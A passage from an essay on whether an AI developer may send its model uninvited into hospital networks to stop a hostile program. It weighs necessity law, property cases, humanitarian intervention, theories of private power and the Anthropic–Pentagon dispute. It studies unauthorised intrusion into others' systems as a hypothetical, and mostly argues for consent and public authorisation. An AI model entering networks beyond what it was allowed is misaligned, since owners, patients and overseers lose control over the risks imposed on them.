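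The Court rejected the defence, reasoning that under any conception of necessity, it fails once the legislature has made a "determination of values". Congress had placed marijuana among drugs with no accepted medical use and allowed a single exception, for government-approved research. The judges could not reopen that decision for suffering patients. The majority added that it was an open question whether federal courts could ever recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the holding narrow and said much of the rest of the opinion was unnecessary to it.

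Whether this defeats the developer depends on what Congress decided about computer intrusion. In the drug statute, Congress denied the benefit that the cooperative claimed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains no finding that emergency repairs are worthless, so the developer can argue that Congress never weighed the lives of hospital patients against an owner's control of its network. A prosecutor could point to bills in 2017 and 2019 that would have let hacking victims take some steps outside their own networks. Congress passed neither, though a bill can fail for many reasons.

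The legislature's decision is clearer in the European AI Act, because Article 46 lets only certain public authorities act first and seek authorisation afterwards. If those rules covered a developer's model and the developer claimed the same freedom, it would be asking a court to extend an exception that the legislature had given only to those authorities.

### Who pays for the damage?

Property law cases on emergencies separate the right to act from the duty to pay. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (Vermont Supreme Court, 1908), a family caught in a storm while sailing on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The owner's servant untied the boat, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The court held that necessity entitled the family to use the dock, so they could sue its owner for casting them off.

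If the same rule covered the hospital repair, a hospital that blocked the model might be liable for the consequences. That would currently be unfair. The servant could see a family in a storm, but a hospital technician could not tell the rescue from the attack and would be sensible to cut the model off. A developer that wants hospitals to let its model work must at least announce what the model is, who sent it and how to stop it.

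*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, settled what a person who uses another's property out of necessity owes the owner. A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw the hull against the dock. The court found that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage because the crew had deliberately preserved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The case is an example of private necessity and matches Feinberg's cabin example.

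When property is destroyed to protect the public, American law has often left the owner to bear the loss. During a fire in San Francisco in December 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had Pascal Surocco's house blown up to stop the flames spreading. Surocco sued for the goods he could have removed with more time. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court awarded him nothing. The fire would have destroyed the house anyway, and the court held that individual rights must give way to such a public necessity. It warned that anyone who destroyed a house without actual or apparent necessity would be liable, and left the legislature free to provide compensation.

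Geary held public office, which the developer does not. But the court based the right on natural law rather than on his position, and American courts have extended public necessity to private citizens. The developer could therefore argue that its action was like fighting a fire and that it owes the hospitals nothing. The comparison is good for computers that the hostile program had already ruined, but poor for a hospital that the program had never reached and whose equipment the model broke, because that hospital was like a house outside the fire's path.

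German property law draws almost exactly this line. Section 228 of the Civil Code, reproduced in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), lets a person damage someone else's object to ward off a danger that the object itself poses, if the damage is necessary and proportionate. An infected computer that is spreading the program is such an object. The person who damages it must pay compensation only if they were to blame for the danger. Section 904 also lets a person interfere with an object that poses no danger if this is necessary to prevent a far greater loss, but the owner can then claim compensation.

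These rules work much better for damage to docks and computers than for harm to people. Feinberg, again following Thomson, believes that even a justified killing can leave the killer with a duty to make amends. In his example, an innocent child is tied to the front of an attacker's tank, and a man can save himself only by blowing up the tank. Feinberg thinks the man may fire, but has a strong obligation to make amends in some way to the child's parents. If the developer's action backfired in the hospital case, the developer would owe something to as many as 5,000 families, and no payment would restore what they had lost. A developer without the money or insurance to pay even what a court would award has, in effect, decided that the victims will bear the losses its decision causes.

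### Managing someone else's affairs

The common law mostly treats an uninvited helper as either a trespasser or a volunteer who has no claim to be paid. Under the Roman doctrine of *negotiorum gestio* (managing another's affairs without a mandate), by contrast, a person who propped up an absent neighbour's collapsing house could recover the expense even if the house later burned down, provided that the work was useful when it began. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany still have versions of this doctrine.

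Book V of the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model European rules that a network of scholars published in 2009, provides a modern version of the law on benevolent intervention in another's affairs. The rules are not binding, but they set out how a rescuer should act. The intervener must act mainly to benefit another person (the "principal") and must have a reasonable ground for acting. The intervener has no reasonable ground if they had a reasonable chance to find out what the principal wanted and did not take it, or if they should have known that the principal would object.

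While acting, the intervener must take reasonable care, follow the principal's likely wishes, and, as far as possible, inform the principal and ask for consent to anything further. Afterwards, the intervener must report and account for what happened without undue delay. The principal must reimburse reasonable expenses. An intervener who breaks these duties may have to pay for damage from a risk they created or increased, but a court can reduce the amount if their reasons for acting make that fair.

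The developer in the hospital case would have the most trouble with the duty to ask, since its staff could probably phone any hospital whose computers its model can reach. The developer must leave out any hospital that refuses, with one exception. Book V also covers a person who performs someone else's duty when an overriding public interest urgently requires it, and in that case the wishes of the person who owed the duty carry less weight. This rule might apply to a hospital that refused help while its patients died, if the hospital had a legal duty to keep its equipment safe and was failing to perform it.

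A hospital can plausibly be treated as the developer's principal if the repair restores its own machines. If the developer enters a hospital's network mainly to stop the program spreading to other hospitals, or if the hospital was never infected, the developer must rely on necessity instead. The right to reimbursement also needs scrutiny, since a company could use it to win customers by repairing thousands of networks uninvited and then billing their owners.

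### Emergencies of the developer's own making

Feinberg's blizzard is unexpected, and the hiker did nothing to cause it. A developer may be partly to blame for the emergency, for example if the program attacking the hospitals had escaped from the developer's own tests.

The moral case for acting is then stronger in one respect. Thomson's *Trolley Problem* discusses the driver of a runaway trolley who will hit five people unless he turns it towards one. If he does nothing, he kills the five, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets them die. On this account, the driver may turn the trolley because killing five is worse than killing one. Thomson calls the account attractive but shows that it does not explain why a bystander may turn the trolley too. The developer that released the program is like the driver, because it has caused every death it fails to prevent.

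Criminal law takes the opposite approach. Delaware denies its defence to anyone at fault for the situation. The Maine Legislature's *Title 17-A, §103. Competing Harms* takes a middle course, following the Model Penal Code. Someone who recklessly or negligently created the choice of harms loses the defence only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough. Under this rule, the careless developer could still plead necessity to a charge of intentionally entering the hospitals' computers, but not to a charge of negligently causing a patient's death. In German law, fault counts against the excuse in section 35, but section 34 does not mention fault.

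The middle course is more sensible. Under Delaware's rule, the company with the greatest ability and strongest duty to stop the program would have a legal reason not to act. It is better to let the developer repair the damage and still punish the developer for letting the program escape. The developer should pay for all the harm, including any caused by a prudent repair, and should not claim its expenses from anyone under *negotiorum gestio*. Its judgement also deserves extra suspicion, because a quick, quiet repair might destroy the evidence of where the program came from.

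A developer can also create an emergency without causing the danger, by failing to seek permission while there is time. Suppose it had known for six months that its model could repair hospital networks and that criminals often attack hospitals, but had never contacted the ministry or offered hospitals a contract. On the night of the attack, it can truthfully say that permission would come too late. Its negligence does not reduce the danger to the patients, and it seems wrong to let them die to punish the company. The company may therefore still be justified in deploying the model, just as a hiker who ignored the weather forecast may still break into the cabin for shelter.

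But a hiker who sets out every winter without food, counting on the cabin, is using necessity to take what she never asked for. The same would be true of a developer that put off asking for authorisation because it preferred to decide for itself. Anyone in the business could have predicted an attack of this sort, though not the exact night. After the first emergency, or after a clear warning, it is harder for the developer to claim that it had no time to ask. It should probably still be allowed to act to save the patients, but it should answer separately for the months in which it could have asked, with a penalty large enough that neglect is never cheaper than asking.

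### Permitted or required?

The lesser-evil argument concludes that the developer may act. Most philosophers who accept such arguments don't think they also establish a duty to act. They think a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but may also leave it alone. *Lesser Evils, Mere Permissions and Justifying Reasons in Law* (2022) points out that this is hard to explain if what we ought to do depends only on our reasons, because it is unclear why reasons strong enough to justify killing someone would be too weak to require turning the trolley.

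Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* that when harming someone is justified as the lesser evil, it is normally also required. She treats these as cases of rescue. People ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless doing so would demand too great a sacrifice or violate someone's rights. If turning the trolley is justified, it infringes the one person's right without violating it, and pulling a switch demands little of the bystander. So the bystander must turn the trolley. On this view, a developer that withheld a justified remedy would be doing wrong.

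The philosophers Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer reply that reasons are often only roughly balanced, a possibility they think Frowe has overlooked. She allows that a person may choose freely when the reasons on each side are exactly equal, but such ties are rare, and saving one more person would break them. A rough balance can survive a small change, as when someone torn between a career in law and one in philosophy is still torn after the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. Similarly, the reasons for saving five people and the reasons for saving six may both roughly balance the reason not to kill one, leaving the bystander free to choose in either case. Lillehammer's *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023) also defends the view that turning is optional, by attacking the central premise of Frowe's argument.

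Rough balance does not justify every refusal to act. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept that a bystander must turn the trolley if enough lives depend on it, and suggest that a hundred would be enough. The hospital case involves far more lives, but the balance is closer. On the stated odds, the model would save 1,200 people on average and kill 500, so quite plausibly neither side outweighs the other. Even on Frowe's view, the developer's engineers might be free to refuse, because a real prospect of prison is a lot to demand of a rescuer.

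A duty to tell the ministry and the hospitals what the model can do is much easier to justify. A phone call takes the developer almost no effort and infringes nobody's rights, so the ordinary duty to rescue covers it without any lesser-evil argument. The developer can therefore be quite sure that it must call, even if it doesn't know whether it may enter the hospitals' computers.

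## May outsiders intervene to protect others without a mandate?

A developer that enters strangers' computers to save patients is in some ways like a state that sends soldiers abroad to stop a massacre. Using force in another country to protect people there, without its government's consent, is called humanitarian intervention. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about what could justify it and whether the intervener needs anyone's permission.

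The best-known answer is *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. Its twelve commissioners, brought together by the Canadian government, faced two opposite complaints. In Rwanda in 1994, UN officials and some permanent members of the Security Council knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide, but the Council refused to do what was needed. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's approval.

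### Six tests

The Commission starts from a rule against intervention, which it compares to the doctor's principle of first doing no harm. A state that wants to intervene must pass six tests.

The test of just cause requires large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing that is under way or imminently likely. An intervener may act before the killing starts if there is clear evidence that it is likely. The commissioners put no number on "large-scale". They included natural disasters in which many people are dying and the state cannot or will not cope or call for help. They excluded systematic racial discrimination, the jailing of political opponents and coups against elected governments, for which they thought sanctions might be the right response.

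Right intention means that the main purpose is to stop the suffering. Other motives may be present, and the Commission thought some self-interest might be politically necessary, since voters have to accept the cost. It suggested looking at whether the intervener acts with others, whether the people it wants to rescue support it, and what neighbouring countries think.

Intervention is a last resort if the intervener has reasonable grounds for believing that milder measures would have failed. It need not have tried them all, because there is often no time. The means are proportional if the operation is the smallest, shortest and least intense that will protect people. The prospects are reasonable if the operation has a fair chance of success and its consequences are unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing. The commissioners accepted that, on this test, some people cannot be rescued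 without unacceptable harm. They thought the test would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council, however strong the case was otherwise.

The remaining test, right authority, concerns who may approve the intervention. The commissioners thought no body was better suited to decide this than the Security Council, and they wanted interveners to seek its approval before acting in every case.

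### When the Security Council fails to act

If the Council rejects a request or does not deal with it in a reasonable time, the Commission offers two other routes. The UN General Assembly can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours of a request. It cannot order military action, but a two-thirds vote in favour would give an intervention considerable legitimacy. A regional organisation can also act within its own area and seek the Council's authorisation afterwards. This form of ratification had precedents in West African operations in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

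The commissioners did not endorse intervention by one or more states without approval from any of these bodies. They thought governments would never agree to a proposal that allowed it. But they warned the Council that if it stood by during a slaughter, some states would act anyway, and that if those states succeeded, the UN's standing would suffer. They left open whether bypassing the Council or letting people die would do more harm to international order.

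They wrote that a permanent member insisting on keeping its own veto is in a difficult position when it claims a right to act because another member's veto has blocked the Council. An AI developer would be in the same position if it lobbied against creating an emergency licensing office and later defended acting without authorisation by saying there was no office to ask.

Four years later, governments adopted a much narrower version in the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005). They accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to take collective action "through the Security Council", case by case, where peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities were manifestly failing. The two paragraphs on the subject provide no alternative if the Council does nothing,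 and they do not mention natural disasters.

The omission of disasters mattered in May 2008, when Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar and the military government held up foreign aid. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested invoking the responsibility to protect to deliver the aid anyway. Other governments and UN officials objected that the 2005 text did not cover natural disasters, and Myanmar's neighbours eventually negotiated access. A criminal attack on hospital computers would probably also fall outside the four crimes the text covers, so a developer that appealed to the responsibility to protect would be relying on the parts of the 2001 proposal that governments declined to adopt.

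### Kosovo and the verdict "illegal but legitimate"

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, from March to June 1999, to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking and expelling Kosovo's Albanian majority. NATO's members did not ask the UN Security Council to authorise the bombing because they expected Russia and China to veto it. Two days into the campaign, the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian-backed demand to stop, but that vote did not authorise the bombing.

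The Independent International Commission on Kosovo judged in *The Kosovo Report* (2000) that NATO's intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. The commission used "legitimate" to mean something close to "morally justified", and did not claim that NATO had a general right to decide such matters.

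The evidence behind the verdict was mixed. Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo during the bombing. Goldstone's panel held that the bombing had not provoked the attacks on civilians but had created conditions that made them feasible. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO's bombs.

Critics of the verdict fear that it invites abuse. A state that expects people to call its illegal war legitimate has less reason to wait for permission, and it will be the first to judge whether its own war qualifies. Russia gave them an example in August 2008, when it invaded Georgia and its foreign minister invoked the responsibility to protect. Russian officials spoke of genocide and some 2,000 dead civilians in South Ossetia. Russian investigators later put the number at 162, and an inquiry commissioned by the European Union found no basis for the charge of genocide.

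Russia might well have invaded Georgia whatever anyone had written about Kosovo, since governments can usually find a pretext. The tests also gave others a way to challenge Russia's justification. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, applied them publicly and argued that the invasion failed, but he could only do so once it had begun. Such criteria are more useful for exposing a bad excuse than for preventing an intervention, unless someone other than the intervener applies them in time. For this reason, the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed review both before and after an intervention.

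A developer could abuse the verdict even more easily. In a war, reporters, refugees and satellites supply evidence that the intervener does not control, but in the hospital case the estimates of how the model will behave would come from the company that wants to use it. Goldstone's panel also had no power to punish NATO, so a developer that invited a few respected outsiders to write a similar report would still not be accountable to anyone.

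### Does a just war need a public authority?

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that a just war needs a sovereign's authority as well as a just cause and a right intention. His main reason was that a private person with a grievance can take it to a superior's court, whereas a sovereign has no superior. Later writers added that a war exposes a whole community to retaliation, so someone entitled to speak for the community should decide whether to wage it. A government can also make peace, make its troops keep to the terms and pay reparations, which a private band usually cannot. And if anyone with a good cause could start a war, there would be many more wars, including many with bad causes.

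In *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), Cécile Fabre rejects the requirement. According to the Diversity Reading List, a guide for philosophy teachers, she starts from the view that individuals matter equally whatever political community they belong to, and that the traditional account of who may kill in war does not respect this.

1. People may use force to defend their basic rights, and may help others defend theirs.
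2. These rights belong to individuals, whether or not they have a state.
3. A state's right to wage war derives from the rights of the individuals it protects.
4. So the lack of a public authority cannot by itself make an otherwise just war unjust.

The case for fighting without a mandate is strong when a government is killing members of a minority among its own people. They have no friendly sovereign to authorise their defence, and it would be cruel to forbid them to fight back until they find one. Fabre's other conditions still apply, so a private group with no hope of success may not start a war.

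A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Cosmopolitan War*, calls Fabre's rejection of legitimate authority neither innovative nor particularly cosmopolitan. This criticism concerns originality and does not refute her argument. *Fabre's Crusade for Justice* raises the more serious objection that her book would permit far more wars than traditional theory does, including "subsistence wars", which very poor people might wage against rich people who withhold what they owe the poor.

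Fabre's argument is harder for a developer to use because the minority it describes fights the soldiers who are killing it, whereas the hospital repair also endangers patients who have attacked no one. Those patients have a stake in the decision, which is one of the traditional reasons for giving it to someone who answers to them.

Aquinas's point about courts also applies, because the developer can turn to a superior, the ministry, unless its answer would come too late. Even then, it is still unclear who speaks for the bystanders.

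Someone who shares Fabre's view could try to answer this objection by adding safeguards, such as requiring the private actor to publish its evidence, consult the people at risk and let independent experts overrule it. These are good safeguards, but each one makes the decision less private. A company that accepted all of them would have built something very like a public authority, and would have conceded most of the case for requiring one.

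### Hired and self-appointed interveners

The political theorist James Pattison asks which available intervener would be best. In *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), he gives the most weight to effectiveness. He also considers whether the intervener fights within moral limits and whether it reflects the wishes of its own people and of those it is trying to save. He gives Security Council authorisation much less weight than these. Developers could find this view attractive, since a developer may be the only actor with a tool that works, but a developer would do badly on both criteria of representation.

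In *Outsourcing the responsibility to protect*, Pattison (2010) argues on largely consequentialist grounds that hiring private military companies to strengthen an intervention might sometimes be justifiable, because states often lack the troops or the will. Pattison (2013) is less favourable to contractors as a general way of raising an army. He compares them with volunteers and conscripts and concludes that volunteer forces are generally the most legitimate. In *The Hazards of Going to War for Profit*, published in Our World, he observes that major Western states can no longer fight without some help from private military companies.

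Executive Outcomes, a company of former South African soldiers, is the outstanding example of what a firm can do. By early 1995 the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front, notorious for mutilating civilians, were close to Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. The military government of Valentine Strasser, who had taken power in a coup, hired the company. With at most a few hundred men and some helicopters, it drove the rebels back from the capital within weeks and later retook the main diamond fields. Many displaced people went home, and the country held elections in early 1996. The usual estimate of the cost is about $35 million for 21 months. A mining company linked to the firm's backers also obtained diamond concessions, which critics regarded as part of the payment.

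The gains did not last. The company left in January 1997, as a peace agreement signed in November 1996 required. In May soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, and invited the rebels to share power. A West African force restored Kabbah the next year, but the war continued until 2002. Supporters of private force blame the company's departure for the collapse, but it is at least as plausible that a few hundred foreigners had been substituting for an army the country still lacked. A hospital network could be similarly vulnerable after an outside AI model repaired it, if nobody on the staff understood what the model had changed.

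Executive Outcomes had a client, though a dubious one, so its success does little to justify a company that intervenes on its own initiative. The test of right authority is who approved the intervention, and a private body can pass it only by working for someone entitled to approve. Even hired force made the UN uneasy. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, said in 1998 that he had considered engaging a private firm to separate fighters from refugees in the Rwandan camps, but that the world "may not be ready to privatize peace". The AI equivalent of the company's contract would be a ministry asking a developer for its model, which is far easier to justify than a developer deploying its model uninvited.

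### From soldiers to software

Most of the six tests can be put to the developer in the hospital case with little change.

| Test | What it asks of the developer | Result in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life, under way or imminent | Passes, if the forecast of 2,000 deaths is sound |
| Right intention | Rescue as the main purpose, with support from those it helps | Unclear until the developer asks the hospitals |
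| Last resort | Good grounds for thinking milder measures would fail | Passes only if repairing the hospitals that consent would save too few people |
| Proportional means | The smallest intervention that will work | Passes only if the model stays out of healthy machines as far as possible and leaves afterwards |
| Reasonable prospects | A fair chance of success, and results unlikely to be worse than inaction | A 60% chance of success and fewer deaths on average, but a 10% chance of 7,000 deaths |
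| Right authority | Approval from a competent public body | Fails unless the ministry agrees |

The tests were written for war, in which the intervener intends to kill people. The developer does not, which is a reason to accept a less serious cause for a software repair than for an invasion, at least when the repair is unlikely to hurt anyone. The hospital repair does not meet that condition, because its expected toll from backfiring is 500 deaths, about the number of civilians Human Rights Watch counted as killed by NATO's bombs.

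The comparison helps the developer least on the question of consent. Interveners act without a government's consent because that government is doing the killing, has collapsed or is letting its people die. The hospitals are victims, and the developer can phone most of them to ask for consent. A ministry that needs 12 hours has not failed its people in the way Rwanda's government did. The case is closer to intervention where a hospital cannot be reached, or where its managers refuse help for bad reasons while patients die.

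NATO's bombs endangered mainly people in Yugoslavia, including the Kosovars they were meant to protect. A model that follows a self-spreading program from network to network could endanger patients in dozens of countries, including some in hospitals the program would never have touched. Permission from one ministry would not cover the others, since a German official has no authority to accept a risk for patients in Brazil. AI deployments have no equivalent of the Security Council, and consulting every affected country overnight would be impossible in practice. A careful developer could keep the model inside the countries whose authorities it could ask, and accept that some patients elsewhere would go without help.

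Armies are slow, which gives others time to object. NATO threatened air strikes months before it carried them out, and its members could have halted the campaign on any of its 78 days. A model might finish repairing a hospital's software in minutes, before the ministry could object. If the model keeps a copy of the old software, the repair may be easier to undo than an air strike, although restoring that copy won't revive a patient who died because a ventilator stopped. The developer can use this ability to undo changes to make up for some of the lost time to object. It can start with a few machines that are not keeping anyone alive, check the results with the hospital's engineers, and give the ministry a working way to stop the model before it goes further.

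## Does it matter that the actor is a private company?

Suppose the hospital repair succeeds, although the developer asked neither the ministry nor the hospitals first. All 2,000 patients live, no working machine breaks, and the developer charges nothing. Many people would thank the company and have no complaint. Some political philosophers think something is still wrong, because a company decided on its own how much risk thousands of strangers would bear.

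### A kind master is still a master

Arthur Ripstein develops this thought in *Force and Freedom* (2009), a reconstruction of Immanuel Kant's political philosophy. On his reading of Kant, everyone has a right to independence: each person alone decides what to do with their own body and belongings. Someone can violate this right without doing damage. In an earlier article, *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein imagines letting himself into someone's home while the owner is out and taking a nap in her bed. He doesn't harm the lock, brings his own sheets, and leaves everything clean. The owner loses nothing and may never find out, but he has still wronged her because he used her home for a purpose she had not chosen.

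A developer that enters a hospital's network, repairs it and leaves is much like this visitor, except that it came to help. On the Kantian view, its good intentions don't remove the wrong, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave because the master decides whether the kindness continues.

Governments also decide things for people without asking each of them, but on Kant's account this does not make a ministry just another master. Without public institutions, people would disagree about where one person's rights end and another's begin, and each would have only their own judgement to go on. Even if they all meant well, the strong would end up imposing their judgement on the weak. Kant concludes that one party's will cannot serve as a law for everyone. Public institutions solve the problem by making and applying general laws in everyone's name, with officials who may use their powers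 only for public purposes. A ministry that approves the repair under such a law acts in everyone's name, which a company cannot do, however wise its staff are.

Kant is also less lenient about necessity than most of the law on the subject. He thinks a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself acts wrongly, even though a court could not sensibly punish him because no penalty would frighten him more than drowning.

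The argument may seem to rule out too much. The woman who smelled gas also entered a house on her own judgement, and hardly anyone thinks she made herself her neighbour's master. A Kantian can reply that the law may permit private people to act in emergencies. The woman then relies on a rule that the legislature made for everyone, and a court can check whether she followed it. This is a good reply, and it implies that most of the Kantian objection would disappear if a legislature let developers repair hospital networks under stated conditions. A developer can't get the same result by guessing what a sensible legislature would have enacted.

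Chiara Cordelli takes the Kantian argument further in *The Privatized State* (2020), which is about governments that hand public functions such as prisons and welfare to private organisations. Contracts and laws leave gaps, so the contractor's staff decide who gets help and how to treat prisoners. Cordelli argues that such decisions settle what rights people have, and that only someone able to act in the citizens' name may make them. A government can't give a private organisation that ability just by signing a contract. Her objection applies to charities as well as for-profit firms.

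This problem remains even when the developer has permission. If the ministry told it only to do whatever it thought best, the developer would still choose which hospitals to repair first and how much danger to accept. To satisfy Cordelli, the ministry would have to make those choices itself. That is difficult, because its officials would depend on the company's engineers to tell them what the model can do. It is also hard to insist on, since few governments have staff who could run a frontier model without the company.

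A reasonable compromise would let the engineers decide how to patch a machine and the ministry decide which patients to expose to risk. The two decisions will sometimes be hard to separate, because restarting a server can endanger a patient whose ventilator depends on it.

### What Lazar's standards ask of the developer

The philosopher Seth Lazar raises similar concerns about AI in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He says one agent has power over another if it can significantly affect the other's interests, options or beliefs and the other cannot do the same in return. He thinks such power conflicts on its face with individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when the powerful use it well. In his view, its use must meet three standards to answer these objections fully: substantive justification (what the power is for), procedural legitimacy (how the agent uses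 it) and proper authority (who uses it).

Substantive justification is the easiest for the developer, because it largely overlaps with the lesser-evil argument. A company defending itself in public would probably focus almost entirely on this justification.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) sets out three requirements for procedural legitimacy. The powerful must use no more power than their purpose requires. They must follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people contest decisions that go against them. The people affected, or their representatives, must be able to hold the powerful to these rules and replace them if necessary.

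The developer could do much of this before any emergency. It could publish a procedure that keeps the model out of healthy machines and sets the order of repair by the number of patients on life support, so that its own customers don't come first. It could also give every hospital a phone number to call to refuse or stop a repair. But it can't make itself replaceable, because only a body with power over the company can do that.

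The developer fails the authority standard unless the ministry or a law lets it act. Lazar argues that anyone exercising power needs the political community's authorisation as well as competence and good procedure. He criticises Apple and Google for lacking that authorisation when they designed their COVID-19 contact-tracing system and so chose for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health.

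Even a licence from the ministry might not be enough if nobody knew about it. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish, the constable cannot show that she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. Likewise, if the ministry approved the repair in a private phone call, hospital technicians facing an unknown program would have no reason to let it continue. The ministry would need to announce its permission in a form the technicians could check within minutes.

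Lazar accepts that a good enough end can override objections to an actor's lack of authority, provided that nobody could achieve something comparably valuable by less objectionable means. Even then, he thinks, a moral residue remains. He suggests that the person directly affected by a justified but unauthorised decision will often have no valid complaint, while the rest of the community does, because it had a right to determine who exercises such power. So a citizen with no relative in any of the hospitals may have a valid complaint even if a patient whose ventilator kept running does not. The hiker could settle his debt by paying the owner of the cabin, but the developer can't settle this complaint by compensating the hospitals, because it belongs to the public.

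Lazar's strictest demands apply to governing, by which he means setting and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. His examples are mostly systems in constant use, such as search engines and social media feeds, so the developer can fairly reply that one night of repairs isn't governing. But Lazar thinks all power over others faces the same three questions, which become more demanding as the stakes rise, and here lives are at stake. The reply would also weaken if the developer intervened repeatedly, because a company that kept a model on standby and decided after each attack which networks to rescue would be running a public service by its own rules.

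Companies sometimes try to make up for their lack of authority by building their own institutions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's having the power to make them. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, for what people accept as rightful, so this is partly a prediction about how the public will react. His evidence is that social media was widely distrusted even though it gave far more people a chance to speak. A developer whose emergency decisions went through an ethics board of its own choosing should expect similar distrust.

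### When public authority is missing or corrupt

These objections depend on there being a public authority worth deferring to. In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that the right to wield political power depends on doing a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of the people under that power, and on respecting those rights in the process. He denies that it requires the consent of the governed, which hardly any government has. If governments get their standing from protecting people, a company that protects people better might claim some standing too.

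This is a reply to Ripstein and to Lazar's authority standard, because it explains how someone could rightfully exercise power that nobody had authorised, for instance after a state has collapsed. It doesn't help the developer much in the hospital case. Buchanan holds that legitimacy requires democratic authorisation where that is possible without endangering basic rights, and the ministry exists and can answer in 12 hours. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he also rules out usurpers, who take power from a legitimate holder. The developer's record of protecting people also consists of only one successful night.

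Jennifer Rubenstein's *Between Samaritans and States* (2015) offers a better reply to Cordelli. Rubenstein studies large international aid organisations, such as Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which provide medical care and clean water where governments do not. She argues that it is misleading to think of them as Good Samaritans, because they make political choices about who gets help, and just as misleading to think of them as governments. They are also often second best, meaning that someone else, frequently a government, could do the job better if it were willing. An aid organisation therefore has to keep asking whether to do the work itself or help someone better placed.

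Her account shows that a private body carrying out a public function can be the least bad arrangement available, and it gives people running a clinic more guidance than a general verdict that they lack legitimacy. A developer that took the role seriously would hand the work over to the hospitals' engineers and the ministry as soon as they could manage it, and would not be free to keep it because it judged itself better at the job.

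The claim that public authority has failed may mean that there is no functioning government. In that case the Kantian objection is weaker, because the developer isn't pre-empting any public decision. Kant would add that people without a government have a duty to help create public institutions.

Alternatively, private interests may have captured the ministry. Suppose the minister blocks the repair to protect the firm whose faulty software let the hostile program in. His refusal then deserves much less respect than an honest one. But a company that wants to act will be quick to see corruption in an official who refuses, so if there is any time, it should take its evidence to a court or another public body.

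The government may also be causing the harm. During the Syrian civil war, MSF ran hospitals in opposition-held areas without permission from the government in Damascus. A government whose forces were bombing hospitals had a poor claim to decide whether new ones could open. But MSF's patients chose to come to it, so the closest equivalent for a developer would be to give its model to hospitals that asked for it, over a hostile government's objections.

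In all these situations, the public body loses some or all of its claim to decide. That claim does not pass to the company, because the hospitals and their patients have a better claim than the company does.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A real dispute over who decides how AI is used reached the courts in 2026. The company involved wanted to withhold its model from certain uses, whereas the developer in the hospital case wants to act. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous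 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

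The government had a better case than Trump's announcement suggested when it called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth had told the company that the department would never let its other suppliers veto its decisions. On this view, elected leaders and their appointees decide, within the law, how the armed forces operate, and a supplier should not block a lawful use it dislikes. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty the armed forces face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused a request in the middle of an operation.

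Here the state is raising Lazar's question about who has authority. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute adds that a democratic state is accountable to all its people, while a company's first concern is to compete and make a profit. He finds the Pentagon's position defensible at the technology's present level, given that the military answers to civilian democratic oversight. He doubts this will be enough once AI is part of all civil life, because the stakes will be too high for governments to act only as customers and occasional regulators.

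Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. The restrictions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see how the department used the model.

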